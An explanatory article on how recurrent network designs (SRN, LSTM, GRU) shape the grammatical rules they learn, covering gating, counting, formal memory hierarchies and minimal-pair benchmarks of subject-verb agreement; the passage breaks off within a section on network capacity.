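# Inductive biases of recurrent networks and what grammatical benchmarks can show about them

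## Recurrent networks, inductive bias and tests of grammar

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one item at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read. This summary, called the state, is a list of numbers. After each word, the network computes a new state from the old one and that word. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman published the best-known simple version in 1990. In the 2010s, its larger descendants were the standard choice for language modelling, which means predicting the next word of a text.

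An ordinary recurrent network has no built-in markers for subjects, phrases or clauses. It receives words in order, and any grammar it shows must have come from training. This makes it a convenient test case for the old question of how much grammar a learner can get from strings of words and how much depends on the learner's own make-up. Researchers study how a network's design affects the way it generalises, meaning which grammatical rule it learns when its training text fits several. They also study whether scores on grammar tests can reveal such effects, because these scores are the most common evidence and many things besides design can change them.

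### The simple recurrent network

Elman's network, which usually goes by the name simple recurrent network or SRN, updates its state with a single formula:

h(t) = f(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b)

Here x(t) is a vector representing the t-th word, h(t−1) is the state before that word, and h(t) is the state after it. W and U are weight matrices and b is a vector of constants; training sets all three. The function f acts on each number separately and is often the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Each position in the state is called a unit, and the entry in row i and column j of W determines how strongly unit j's old value affects unit i's new value.

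A toy example in the lecture notes of Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, illustrates what a state can hold. The vocabulary has six words, three of praise ("great", "nice", "good") and three of blame. The state has two numbers, both zero at the start. A word of praise adds one to the first number, a word of blame adds one to the second, and there is no f. After any string of words, the state holds the number of words of each kind but not their order. The states of trained networks are much harder to read, but they too preserve some facts about the sentence so far and lose others. For grammar, a useful fact to preserve would be that the subject is plural.

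To turn the state into a prediction, the language model stores an output vector e(w) for every word w in its vocabulary. It multiplies this vector with the state, position by position, and adds up the products. The sum is the word's score. A function named softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(next word is w) = exp(e(w) · h(t)) / (sum of exp(e(v) · h(t)) over all words v)

The results are all positive and add up to 1. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its successive words and of a marker for the end of the sentence. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, is computed from the same probabilities. It measures how badly the model predicts text it did not see in training, so lower is better. The model can use only the information about earlier words that is in h(t). If h(t) is the same after "the key to the cabinet"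 and "the keys to the cabinet", the model will give "is" the same probability after both phrases, and likewise for "are".

In the SRN, W transforms the old state the same way whatever the new word is. Gated networks, most commonly the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), relax this constraint. A gate is a value between 0 and 1 that the network learns to compute at each word, and it sets how much of a stored or incoming value passes through.

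The designer can also change the network's capacity, meaning its number of units, layers and parameters. Another option is to change its connectivity, meaning which units of the state may influence which others, and with what sign or order. In the SRN any unit may influence any other, because every entry of W can take any value. If the designer fixes every off-diagonal entry of W at zero, the number of units stays the same, but each unit depends only on its own past value and the new word.

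### Where recurrent networks stand in 2026

The Transformer, introduced in 2017, has displaced these networks as language models. It stores a separate record of each earlier word and, at every step, uses a mechanism called attention to calculate how much weight to give each record. Speed was a large part of its appeal. An SRN needs h(t−1) to compute h(t), so it has to process a training text in order, whereas a Transformer can process all positions at once. SRNs also suffer from vanishing and exploding gradients, meaning that the signals used in training to correct the network's weights shrink or grow very large as they travel back over many words. Cotterell and colleagues link this to the difficulty of learning dependencies between distant words.

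Attention has costs of its own, however. The store of records grows with the text, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of its length. This has revived interest in recurrence, in a modified form. Newer layers with names such as Mamba and Gated DeltaNet keep a state of fixed size but make the update linear in the old state, roughly

s(t) = A(t) s(t−1) + B(t)

where A(t) and B(t) depend on the current input. No f wraps around the old state. Two such steps in a row therefore amount to one step of the same form, with A(2)A(1) as the multiplier, and a computer can group a long chain of them as it likes and work on the groups in parallel.

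Most models that use these layers are hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with attention layers. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, list eleven high-scoring models with downloadable weights as of September 2026. Five of them, including Kimi K3 and three models of the Qwen3.8 family, are hybrids, and all eleven use attention. The usual explanation for keeping attention is that a fixed-size state is bad at recalling exact items from earlier in a text, but the recurrent layers also contribute to recall. When Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, disabled the earliest recurrent layer of several hybrids, accuracy on looking up words in a short list fell to 0.05 or below, even with every attention layer intact.

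Models without attention can come close to a small Transformer on general prediction. Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, trained one to imitate a Transformer with about a billion parameters. It reached a perplexity of 14.01, compared with the Transformer's 13.86, though gaps remained on some tasks.

The experiments that link a design choice to learned grammar mostly used SRNs, LSTMs and GRUs that were tiny by present standards. Their results may not carry over to the linear recurrent layers of 2026, whose update has a different form and which usually work alongside attention.

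### Inductive bias

Suppose a network is trained to rewrite English sentences from the past tense into the present, with examples such as "my yak swam", which should become "my yak swims". The past tense of an English verb is the same for one yak or many, so the network has to use the other words to choose between "swims" and "swim". It could learn a hierarchical rule, stated over the phrase structure of the sentence, that the verb agrees with its subject. It could also learn that the verb agrees with the most recent noun, which is a linear rule, stated over word order alone. In "my yak swims" the subject is also the most recent noun, and if every training sentence is like this, both rules fit the training data perfectly.

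The network is then given "my zebra by the yaks swam". The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with the subject, "zebra", and gives "swims", while the linear rule makes it agree with the most recent noun, "yaks", and gives "swim". Both rules fit the training data equally well, so if the network regularly favours one, the reason is its inductive bias. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes its outputs match one generalisation more often than another that fits the training data equally well. The example comes from *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), which found that ordinary recurrent networks overwhelmingly produced "swim". *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages* (2019) found a similar leaning towards the most recent noun.

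Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so a learner that goes beyond its examples must have some bias. Linguists know this from the debate over how children acquire grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) recounts that the speech a child hears is compatible with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same complex rules. Noam Chomsky concluded that children must have innate constraints specific to language. Neural networks entered this debate because they appear to have no such constraints, so what they learn or fail to learn bears on whether the constraints are necessary.

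A network's bias is different from its expressive power, which is the set of rules or languages that some setting of its weights can compute. Under idealised assumptions, SRNs can model any computable language, as Cotterell and colleagues note. So a lack of expressive power doesn't explain the error in "my zebra by the yaks swim". McCoy and colleagues checked this for the recurrent network they used, and it learned either rule about equally well when the training sentences settled which one was right. An expressive-power result shows what a network can compute with some setting of its weights, but not whether training will find that setting.

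Capacity is also distinct from bias, although the two interact. Adding units enlarges the set of functions a network can compute. It may also change which function training finds among those the smaller network could already compute, and only this second effect concerns bias. A small network that fails on long sentences may simply lack the capacity to process them.

The training run also affects which solution a network reaches. Training starts from random weights, adjusts them in small steps to reduce the prediction error, and stops at one of a vast number of settings that fit the data. Where it stops depends partly on the seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. McCoy and colleagues found that networks that differed only in their seed leaned towards opposite rules. An architecture's bias is therefore a tendency over many runs, and one trained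 network is weak evidence about it.

Inductive bias can come from a network's starting weights as well as its architecture. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of network, including LSTMs and Transformers, across 430 trained models. In one task, a network saw a few labelled objects and had to infer the concept behind the labels. With five examples and random starting weights, average accuracy ranged from 0.635 to 0.734, depending on the type of network and the format of the input.

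The researchers then used meta-learning, which trains on many related tasks to find starting weights (and here learning rates) that suit them. Accuracy then ranged from 0.823 to 0.858, so the networks did better and differed less. None of the three tasks involved grammar, and every design still did badly on problems far from those it had trained on. Even so, the result suggests that a phrase like "the bias of the LSTM" is best read as shorthand for the bias of the LSTM with conventional starting weights and training.

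### Agreement, reflexives and negative polarity items

Researchers look for bias in constructions where a rule about structure and a rule about word order give different results. The most popular is subject-verb agreement, which *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) established as a test for recurrent networks. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". A noun like "cabinet", which stands between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor. People also sometimes make agreement errors in such sentences.

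"The roses in the vase by the door are red" has two attractors, "vase" and "door". "The keys to the cabinets are on the table" has none, because the intervening noun is plural like the subject, so a network that always made the verb agree with the most recent noun would get it right without identifying the subject. The distance between subject and verb has no fixed limit, so a model that looks back only over the last few words will fail on some sentences.

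Reflexive pronouns such as "herself" and "themselves" have to match an earlier noun, usually the subject of their own clause. In "The queen whom the guards admire blamed herself", "herself" matches "queen". The noun "guards" is closer, but it is the subject of "admire", so replacing "herself" with "themselves" makes the sentence ungrammatical.

Negative polarity items, or NPIs, are words such as "ever" and "any" (in some of its uses) that need a suitable context, typically the scope of a negation, which is the part of the sentence the negation applies to. "No student has ever failed" is acceptable, but "Most students have ever failed" is not. The word that makes the NPI acceptable, here "no", is its licensor. The licensor must also be in the right position. "No student that the teachers praised has ever failed" is acceptable, but "The student that no teachers praised has ever failed" is not,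 even though "no" comes before "ever" in both. In the second sentence, the scope of "no" ends with the relative clause that contains it. A learner with a linear rule, such as "allow 'ever' after any negative word", would accept both sentences. Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen's widely used 2018 test set covers agreement, reflexives and NPIs.

Agreement and reflexives require two words to match in a feature such as number, but whether an NPI is licensed depends partly on meaning. Some contexts with no negative word, such as questions and "if" clauses, also license "ever". This difference affects how to read the results.

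### Minimal pairs and their scores

A language model's output does not directly show which rule the model has learned, but the model assigns every sentence a probability. Targeted syntactic evaluation therefore uses minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and the other not. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) gives the example "Angela likes Connie" and "Angela like Connie". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Its score on a grammatical phenomenon is the proportion of pairs it passes, so random guessing scores 50% on average.

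Which probabilities matter in the comparison depends on where the two sentences differ. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" begin with the same five words, so the probabilities of those words cancel. That leaves the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", each multiplied by the probability of the remaining words given that verb. Some experimenters compare only the two verbs, and the two methods can disagree if the remaining words are more probable after the less probable verb. In the NPI pair with "No student" and "Most students", the sentences differ from the first word on, so the whole-sentence comparison also includes how likely a sentence is to begin with "no" rather than "most", which has nothing to do with "ever".

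The largest English collection in common use is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. According to *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), it has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 phenomena, grouped into 12 categories. The pairs were generated automatically, and English speakers then validated them. Many studies report only the average score. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, cautions that such composite scores give equal weight to very different cases and may hide differences in difficulty between them.

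A long grammatical sentence full of rare words can be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains how probability can still provide evidence about grammar. Much of what makes a sentence likely is what it conveys, so two sentences with nearly the same meaning should have related probabilities, and the remaining difference can reflect grammar. The paper tested this account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As predicted, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the differences within pairs were correlated between models and people. Across unrelated sentences, probability separated the grammatical from the ungrammatical poorly. Comparing probabilities is therefore sound within a well-made pair, but the probability of a single sentence does not measure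 its grammaticality.

Bazin and colleagues report an objection by Evelina Leivada and co-authors that people can judge a sentence without seeing its ungrammatical version, so a model that only has to choose between the two faces an easier test. This is a good reason to be careful when comparing models with people, but it matters less when comparing two networks on the same test.

### What identification requires

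If an LSTM passed 80% of the agreement pairs with attractors and an SRN passed 70%, the difference would not establish that gates bias a network towards the hierarchical rule. That would require identification, which means showing that a pattern of scores is due to a particular bias and to nothing else that varied. The LSTM may have had more parameters, a luckier seed or more tuning. It may also have gained its ten points by being a better language model overall, including at distinguishing singular from plural nouns.

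Ordinary English contains sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", so a network trained on enough of it has had evidence against the linear rule. A high score shows that the network used this evidence, but it could have started with a strong bias towards the most recent noun and overcome it. For a score to bear directly on bias, the training data must be consistent with all the competing rules, and the test must use a generalisation set, which consists of sentences of a type withheld from training on which those rules give different answers.

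It also helps to look at how scores vary across sentence types, not just at the overall score. A network that makes the verb agree with the most recent noun will pass every pair without intervening nouns and fail every pair with a single attractor. On an equal mix of the two types, it scores 50%, the same as a network that guesses.

A comparison that meets these conditions still needs many seeds for each design and should preferably cover more than one phenomenon. McCoy and colleagues argue that a network may follow the hierarchical rule on one task because of some quirk of that task, so they count only a preference that recurs across tasks as evidence of a general hierarchical bias.

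It is hard to hold everything else fixed when comparing models. In November 2026 the research institute Ai2 released Olmicro, five hybrid models in which 80% of the layers are recurrent, to give researchers a controlled way to study how models learn. All five follow the same recipe and differ in size, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. But the pretraining data also grow with the model, from 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026). If the largest model were the best at agreement, either its size or the amount of text it was trained on could explain the result.

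Gates cause a similar problem. An LSTM has three gates and a vector of candidate values, each with its own W, U and b, so an LSTM layer has four times as many parameters as an SRN layer with the same number of units. If an experimenter gives both layers the same number of parameters, the LSTM must have fewer units, and so a smaller state for storing whether the subject is singular or plural.

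## Gating: what LSTM and GRU units can keep and count

To predict the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a network has to keep the information that "keys" is plural while it reads three more words. In other sentences, twenty or more words separate the subject from the verb. Gates make it easier to keep a value that long, and in the LSTM they also allow counting. It is less clear whether either ability makes a network prefer one grammatical rule to another.

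### Why a plain recurrent unit loses information

An SRN unit might hold a positive value after a plural subject and a negative value after a singular one. If we ignore the squashing function and the other units, each new word only multiplies the old value by a fixed weight. Over 20 words, a value of 1 shrinks to about 0.12 with a weight of 0.9 and to about 0.82 with a weight of 0.99, but grows to about 6.7 with a weight of 1.1.

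The same products cause vanishing and exploding gradients, because training corrects the weights according to how much a small change in the state at the subject would change the prediction at the verb. With a weight of 0.9, only about an eighth of the correction reaches a subject 20 words back.

The squashing function makes storage easier but learning harder. A tanh unit that multiplies its own old value by 2 settles at about +0.96 or −0.96 and stays there until a strong input flips it, so an SRN can hold a subject's number indefinitely. But tanh is almost flat near those values, so a small change in the unit shrinks to about 0.17 of its size at each step and has practically vanished after 20 steps. Training therefore gets almost no signal about a subject that far back.

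### The LSTM, gate by gate

The LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second vector to the state, the cell c(t). In its usual form, the network computes the following after each word:

forget gate: f(t) = σ(W_f h(t−1) + U_f x(t) + b_f)

input gate: i(t) = σ(W_i h(t−1) + U_i x(t) + b_i)

output gate: o(t) = σ(W_o h(t−1) + U_o x(t) + b_o)

candidate: k(t) = tanh(W_k h(t−1) + U_k x(t) + b_k)

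cell: c(t) = f(t) ∘ c(t−1) + i(t) ∘ k(t)

state: h(t) = o(t) ∘ tanh(c(t))

The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and ∘ multiplies two vectors position by position. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell the unit keeps when it reads a new word, and the input gate sets how much of the candidate the unit adds to the cell. The output gate sets how much of the cell appears in h(t), which the network uses to compute the next prediction and the next gate values.

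The table tracks one cell unit through "keys to the cabinet", using invented gate values. The unit starts at 0. A candidate value of +1 stands for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one.

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 0.05 | 0.95 | +1 | 0.95 |
| to | 0.99 | 0 | any | 0.94 |
| the | 0.99 | 0 | any | 0.93 |
| cabinet | 0.99 | 0.02 | −1 | 0.90 |

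The output gate can stay near 0 until "cabinet", the last word before the verb. If the gate then opens fully, this unit of h(t) is tanh(0.90), or about 0.72, and the model can use this value to make "are" more probable than "is".

If only the gates at "cabinet" change, to 0.1 for the forget gate and 0.9 for the input gate, the cell goes from 0.93 to −0.81, which stands for a singular, and the model predicts "is". With these gate values, the unit always holds the grammatical number of the most recent noun. The LSTM equations are thus equally compatible with the linear and hierarchical rules, and the gate weights learned in training determine which one the model follows.

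The SRN applies the same W at every word, whereas an LSTM's forget gate can be 0.05 at a new subject and 0.99 everywhere else. The gate also scales the correction signal that travels back along the cell, so if it stays at 0.99, about 82% of the signal remains after 20 words.

The cell update also has its own bias. In *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) expanded the cell equation to show that c(t) is a weighted sum of all the candidates so far. The weight of an earlier word is the input gate at that word multiplied by the forget gates at every later word. No gate exceeds 1, so a word's weight can only fall as the sentence goes on, which Levy and colleagues describe as an inductive bias towards nearby words. The closer the forget gates stay to 1, the weaker this bias is.

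### Number units in a trained network

Real LSTMs develop units like the one in the table. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) examined a two-layer language model with 650 units per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. They set each unit to zero in turn and tested the model on subject-verb agreement. Two units stood out, one that stored plural subjects and one that stored singular subjects.

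In sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy", removing the plural unit cut the model's verb-number accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0%. When the subject was singular and the intervening noun plural, removing the singular unit cut accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2%. When the verb directly followed the subject, removing any single unit made little difference.

The gates of these units behaved much as in the table. At the subject, the forget gate closed and cleared the cell, and the input gate opened if the subject had the number that the unit stores. From then until the verb, the forget gate stayed near 1 and the input gate near 0. The only difference from the table was that the input gate stayed slightly open for one more word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

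These gates depend partly on a third unit, which Lakretz and colleagues call a syntax unit. Its activity rises from the main subject to its verb and drops right after, even if a relative clause with its own verb comes between them. It has strong positive weights into the forget gates of both number units and strong negative weights into their input gates. While it is active, it therefore keeps the stored number in place and blocks input from new nouns.

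Ten other units in the same layer held the grammatical number of the most recent noun. Removing them reduced accuracy on the easy sentences, in which no other noun comes between subject and verb. The network therefore had storage suited to both the hierarchical and the linear rule, and Lakretz and colleagues suspect that interference from the recent-noun units causes some of its agreement errors.

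The key findings held with other seeds and training settings. They don't show which rule an LSTM would prefer if its training text were consistent with both, because Wikipedia text contains plenty of evidence against the linear rule.

### The GRU

The GRU, which Kyunghyun Cho and co-authors proposed in 2014, has two gates and no separate cell:

update gate: z(t) = σ(W_z h(t−1) + U_z x(t) + b_z)

reset gate: r(t) = σ(W_r h(t−1) + U_r x(t) + b_r)

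candidate: k(t) = tanh(W_k (r(t) ∘ h(t−1)) + U_k x(t) + b_k)

state: h(t) = z(t) ∘ h(t−1) + (1 − z(t)) ∘ k(t)

A GRU's update gate replaces the LSTM's forget and input gates. If it is 0.99, the unit keeps 99% of its old value and takes 1% from the candidate. (Some papers define the gate the other way, so that 0.99 means taking 99% from the candidate.) The reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate, so the network can compute a new value that ignores the old state. A GRU has no output gate, so whatever a unit stores is visible to the rest of the network at every word.

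A GRU can store a subject's number as easily as an LSTM can. Suppose a GRU unit has the value 0.95 after "keys" and its update gate is 0.99 for the next three words, so it keeps 99% of its value at each word. Even if the candidate value is −1 every time, the unit only falls to 0.89. But an LSTM unit can keep its old value in full and add a new one to it, with its forget and input gates both at 1, while a GRU unit can't because its weights on the old and new values always sum to 1.

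### Why the LSTM can count

A counter is a store that can go up by one, go down by one, and show whether it is at zero. The usual example of a task that needs one is recognizing strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) asked which recurrent networks can count under realistic conditions, with limited numerical precision and fixed computation per symbol. The older proofs that SRNs can compute anything rely on encoding a whole history in the digits of one number. In 32-bit arithmetic, one such scheme can store only about 15 symbols.

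An LSTM unit counts by holding its forget and input gates at 1 and setting the candidate to +1 for "a" and −1 for "b". It ignores a symbol if the input gate is 0 while the forget gate stays at 1, and it resets the count to zero if both gates are 0. The table shows such a unit reading "aaabbb", next to a GRU unit with the same candidates and an update gate fixed at 0.9.

| Read so far | LSTM cell | GRU unit |
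|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.10 |
| aa | 2 | 0.19 |
| aaa | 3 | 0.27 |
| aaab | 2 | 0.14 |
| aaabb | 1 | 0.03 |
| aaabbb | 0 | −0.07 |

The LSTM cell returns to exactly zero when the numbers of a's and b's match. (It would also be at zero after "abab", so a second unit has to record whether an "a" has followed a "b".) The GRU unit does not end at zero, and its error grows with length. Each new "a" moves it a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so its values after 50 and after 100 a's differ by only about 0.005, and in both cases the seventh "b" takes it below zero. Other gate values would only change the length at which this problem appears, because the unit's state is a weighted average of numbers between −1 and 1 and so stays in that range.

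The SRN with tanh has the same limit on each unit. Weiss and colleagues proved that no SRN can combine its units into a binary counter that has three or more digits and goes up on one symbol and down on another. Each symbol adds a fixed vector before the squashing, so the difference between the effects of "up" and "down" is the same in every state. At a count of 1 (binary 001), "up" has to turn the middle digit on and "down" has to leave it off. At a count of 3 (binary 011), "up" has to turn it off and "down" has to leave it on, so no fixed difference works for both counts.

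Weiss and colleagues then trained ten-unit LSTMs and GRUs on aⁿbⁿ for n up to 100. The LSTM judged strings correctly up to n = 256. Beyond that it accepted strings with one "b" too many, because its gates never quite reached 1 and small errors built up. The GRU accepted an extra "b" from n = 39 on, within its training range, and stopped accepting correct strings above n = 198. On random test strings the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. On a harder language with equal runs of a's, b's and c's, they scored 98.6% and 86.9%. Plots showed one or two of the LSTM's cell units climbing and falling steadily, but the GRU's units had no such clear pattern.

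This kind of counting is "unbounded" only in an idealised sense. Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, proved that finite-precision GRUs recognise exactly the languages that finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states, can recognise. They proved the same for SRNs with the activation function max(0, x), which Weiss and colleagues class as able to count. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because any network with a fixed number of bits, including an LSTM, has finitely many states and cannot count forever. In practice, the networks differ in how high they can count. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly, so a cell that moves in steps of one can count that high.

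### A hierarchy of memory

Merrill, Weiss and colleagues generalised this comparison in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (2020). They analysed saturated networks, the limit reached when all of a network's weights are multiplied by a number that grows without bound. In this limit, each gate is exactly 0 or 1 and each tanh is −1 or +1. They studied how the number of distinct configurations a network can reach grows with the input length n.

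In a saturated GRU, each unit either keeps its old value or takes a new one of −1 or +1, so the number of configurations doesn't grow with length. In a saturated LSTM, a cell unit can hold any whole number from −n to n. That is 41 values after 20 words and 201 after 100. The memory in bits is the logarithm of the number of configurations, which gives the following classes:

| Memory in bits | Architectures (saturated) |
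|---|---|
| Constant | SRN, GRU |
| Grows with log n | LSTM, QRNN |
| Grows with n | Stack RNN |

The QRNN (quasi-recurrent neural network) is a simplified LSTM whose gates and candidates depend only on the last few words, not on the state. A stack RNN adds a store where the last item in is the first one out, and can keep a complete record of its input.

An LSTM's gates also read h(t−1), which can show whether a count is at zero, so the count can affect what the network does next. A saturated QRNN can raise and lower a count, but the count can't affect its later steps in this way. To recognize strings that start with aⁿbⁿ and continue with anything at all, a network has to detect when the numbers of a's and b's match and remember it whatever symbols follow. Merrill and colleagues proved that a saturated LSTM can do this and that a one-layer saturated QRNN can't, whatever classifier is applied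 to its final state. A second QRNN layer removes the limitation if the language also includes the empty string.

They trained ordinary, unsaturated networks on strings of length 64 and tested them on strings of up to 2,048 symbols. In the corrected results, the LSTM and the two-layer QRNN reached similar accuracy on this language, and one-layer QRNNs did worse. On a simpler counting language, every model was perfect at length 64, but the one-layer QRNN's accuracy dropped first as the strings got longer. The original runs had mistakenly used a QRNN whose input gate was tied to its forget gate, as in a GRU, and that version couldn't reach 100% on the simpler language even at length 64.

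Counting keeps less information than a full record, and the difference matters for grammar because clauses can nest. In "The keys that the man holds are old", the verbs "holds" and "are" match their subjects in reverse order. If a network kept one count of singular subjects waiting for a verb and another of plural ones, both would be 1 after "man", and the counts would not show which verb form comes first.

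Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, studied the equivalent problem with brackets. They trained very small networks of each design ten times on strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of 52 to 100. With one type of bracket, which requires only a counter, the median accuracy was 100% for the LSTM, 84.4% for the GRU and 7.2% for the SRN. With two types that had to nest properly, all three medians were 0.2% or lower.

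The networks for two bracket types had only four units, so they may have failed partly because they were too small. Human sentences also rarely nest more than two or three clauses deep, and a network can handle a fixed depth by using a few units for each level. The classes of the hierarchy describe what happens as strings grow without limit, so they are a poor guide to sentences of twenty words.

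### Which gates matter

In *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) trained 5,400 networks on speech recognition, handwriting recognition and music prediction to compare the standard LSTM with variants that each changed one component. They searched for good training settings separately for each variant. Removing the forget gate or the tanh on the cell's output significantly hurt performance on all three tasks. Removing the input gate or the output gate hurt performance only on speech and handwriting. Setting the input gate to one minus the forget gate, as the GRU does, made no significant difference to average performance on any task.

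Levy and colleagues replaced parts of medium and large LSTMs with simpler versions and measured the resulting models' perplexity on English newspaper text.

| Model | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 |
| Candidate depends on the current word only | 80.5 | 76.0 |
| Same, and no output gate | 81.6 | 78.5 |
| Candidate and gates depend on the current word only | 83.3 | 82.9 |
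| No gates and no cell (an SRN) | 140.9 | 126.1 |

Although all the models used settings tuned for the full LSTM, a version with a simpler candidate did slightly better. Removing the gates and the cell made performance far worse. The pattern was broadly similar in question answering, parsing and translation. Levy and colleagues conclude that the LSTM gets most of its power from the gated running sum in the cell.

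The model in the fourth row is relevant to Merrill and colleagues' hierarchy because, like a QRNN, it has gates that don't depend on its state, so they can't change in response to its counts. In the medium configuration, its perplexity was as good as the full LSTM's. A real difference in expressive power can therefore have little effect on a measure of overall prediction such as perplexity.

Later work mostly confirms the importance of the forget gate. The original 1997 LSTM had none, so its cell kept everything. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) reports that an LSTM with only this gate beat the full version on five tasks. *Hierarchically Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Sequence Modeling* (2023) found that a newer recurrent language model with about a billion parameters also depended on its forget gate. Without it, the model had a perplexity of 57.42, while a rival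 recurrent design with a forget gate reached 4.92.

There is at least one clear exception, a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, studied in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Fixing the forget gate at its average value lowered the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 2.66%. Doing the same to the input gate, the output gate or the candidate left the network unable to solve any. The method also differs from that of Greff and colleagues, who retrained each variant and so gave the network a chance to compensate for the missing part. Disabling a part after training shows only what one trained network relies on.

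None of these ablations tested grammar. They show that an LSTM needs to control what it discards to predict language well, but they don't show that it uses this control to remember the subject's number until the verb. A network that discards the number at every new noun would also use its forget gate.

### From counting to grammar

Counting could plausibly lead a network to prefer linear rules. A unit that adds one per word holds the position of the current word, so the network can easily express rules that refer to position. McCoy and colleagues proposed this to explain why LSTMs and GRUs generalised differently when they learned to form English questions, and tested it by bounding the LSTM's cell and removing the bound on the GRU's state.

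One weakness of the argument is that the linear rules in these experiments hardly need a counter. A GRU or an SRN can make a verb agree with the most recent noun by overwriting one stored value at each noun. It can move the first auxiliary verb of a sentence to the front by storing that verb and recording that it has found one.

Counting can also help a network follow hierarchical rules. When a sentence's phrase structure is written with brackets, a reader can find the main clause by counting how many brackets are still open. Weiss and colleagues point out that systems for processing such bracketed sentences had used LSTMs and not GRUs. A network that counted open clauses could use the count to ignore nouns inside relative clauses. Counting can therefore help with both kinds of rule, depending on what the network learns to count.

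The results on agreement don't fit the counting explanation well either. In McCoy and colleagues' task of changing verbs from past to present, GRUs preferred agreement with the most recent noun as strongly as LSTMs did, although a GRU can't count without limit. If counting contributes to linear preferences, it does so only in some tasks, and other causes produce the same preference elsewhere.

All three designs can represent both agreement rules for sentences of ordinary length, so which rule a network learns depends on how easily training finds the weights for each.

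McCoy and colleagues' GRUs could learn to make the main verb agree with either the subject or the most recent noun, but they strongly preferred the most recent noun. When the training sentences fit only one of these rules, the GRUs gave the main verb the right form in 91% of test sentences, whichever rule it was. When the training sentences fit both rules, the median GRU made the verb agree with the subject in only 4% of the sentences where the two rules require different verb forms.

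## Capacity: how network size affects learned grammar

To make verbs agree with their subjects, a network must store whether each subject is singular or plural until its verb appears. A handful of units is enough for this, but small networks make many more agreement errors than larger ones. The error rate stops falling at a few hundred units per layer, where it is still well above zero.

### How much memory nested subjects need

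In "The keys that the man whom the dogs chase holds are old", three subjects still need a verb after "dogs". The verbs then come in reverse order: "chase" belongs to "dogs", "holds" to "man" and "are" to "keys". To get all three verbs right, the network must have stored whether each noun is singular or plural by the time it has read "dogs". That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities, which fit into three bits. If the network must also store how many subjects still need a verb, from none to three, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possibilities, which fit into four bits.

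Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, generalised this calculation to strings of nested brackets. The brackets come in k types, each closing bracket must match the latest one still open, and at most m can be open at once. Singular and plural subjects are like two types of opening bracket, and their verbs are like the closing brackets. To predict which closing bracket may come next, all the way back to the first, a network needs a different state for each of the k^m possible sequences of m open brackets. A network with d units of p bits each has 2^(dp) states, so

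2^(dp) ≥ k^m, which means d ≥ m log₂(k) / p

This lower bound holds for any way of updating the state. Hewitt and colleagues also constructed weights that bring an SRN and an LSTM within a constant factor of it. Both networks divide the state into m slots and use them as a stack.

An opening bracket should shift the stack down one slot and a closing bracket should shift it up, but the SRN applies the same recurrent weight matrix W at every step. It therefore keeps two copies of the slots and computes both shifts at once. The input then adds a large negative number to the copy with the wrong shift, and the squashing function turns that copy into zeros.

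The LSTM needs only one copy because its gates select which slot to use. The input gate opens at the first free slot to store a new bracket, the forget gate erases the top slot when a bracket closes, and the output gate shows only the top slot.

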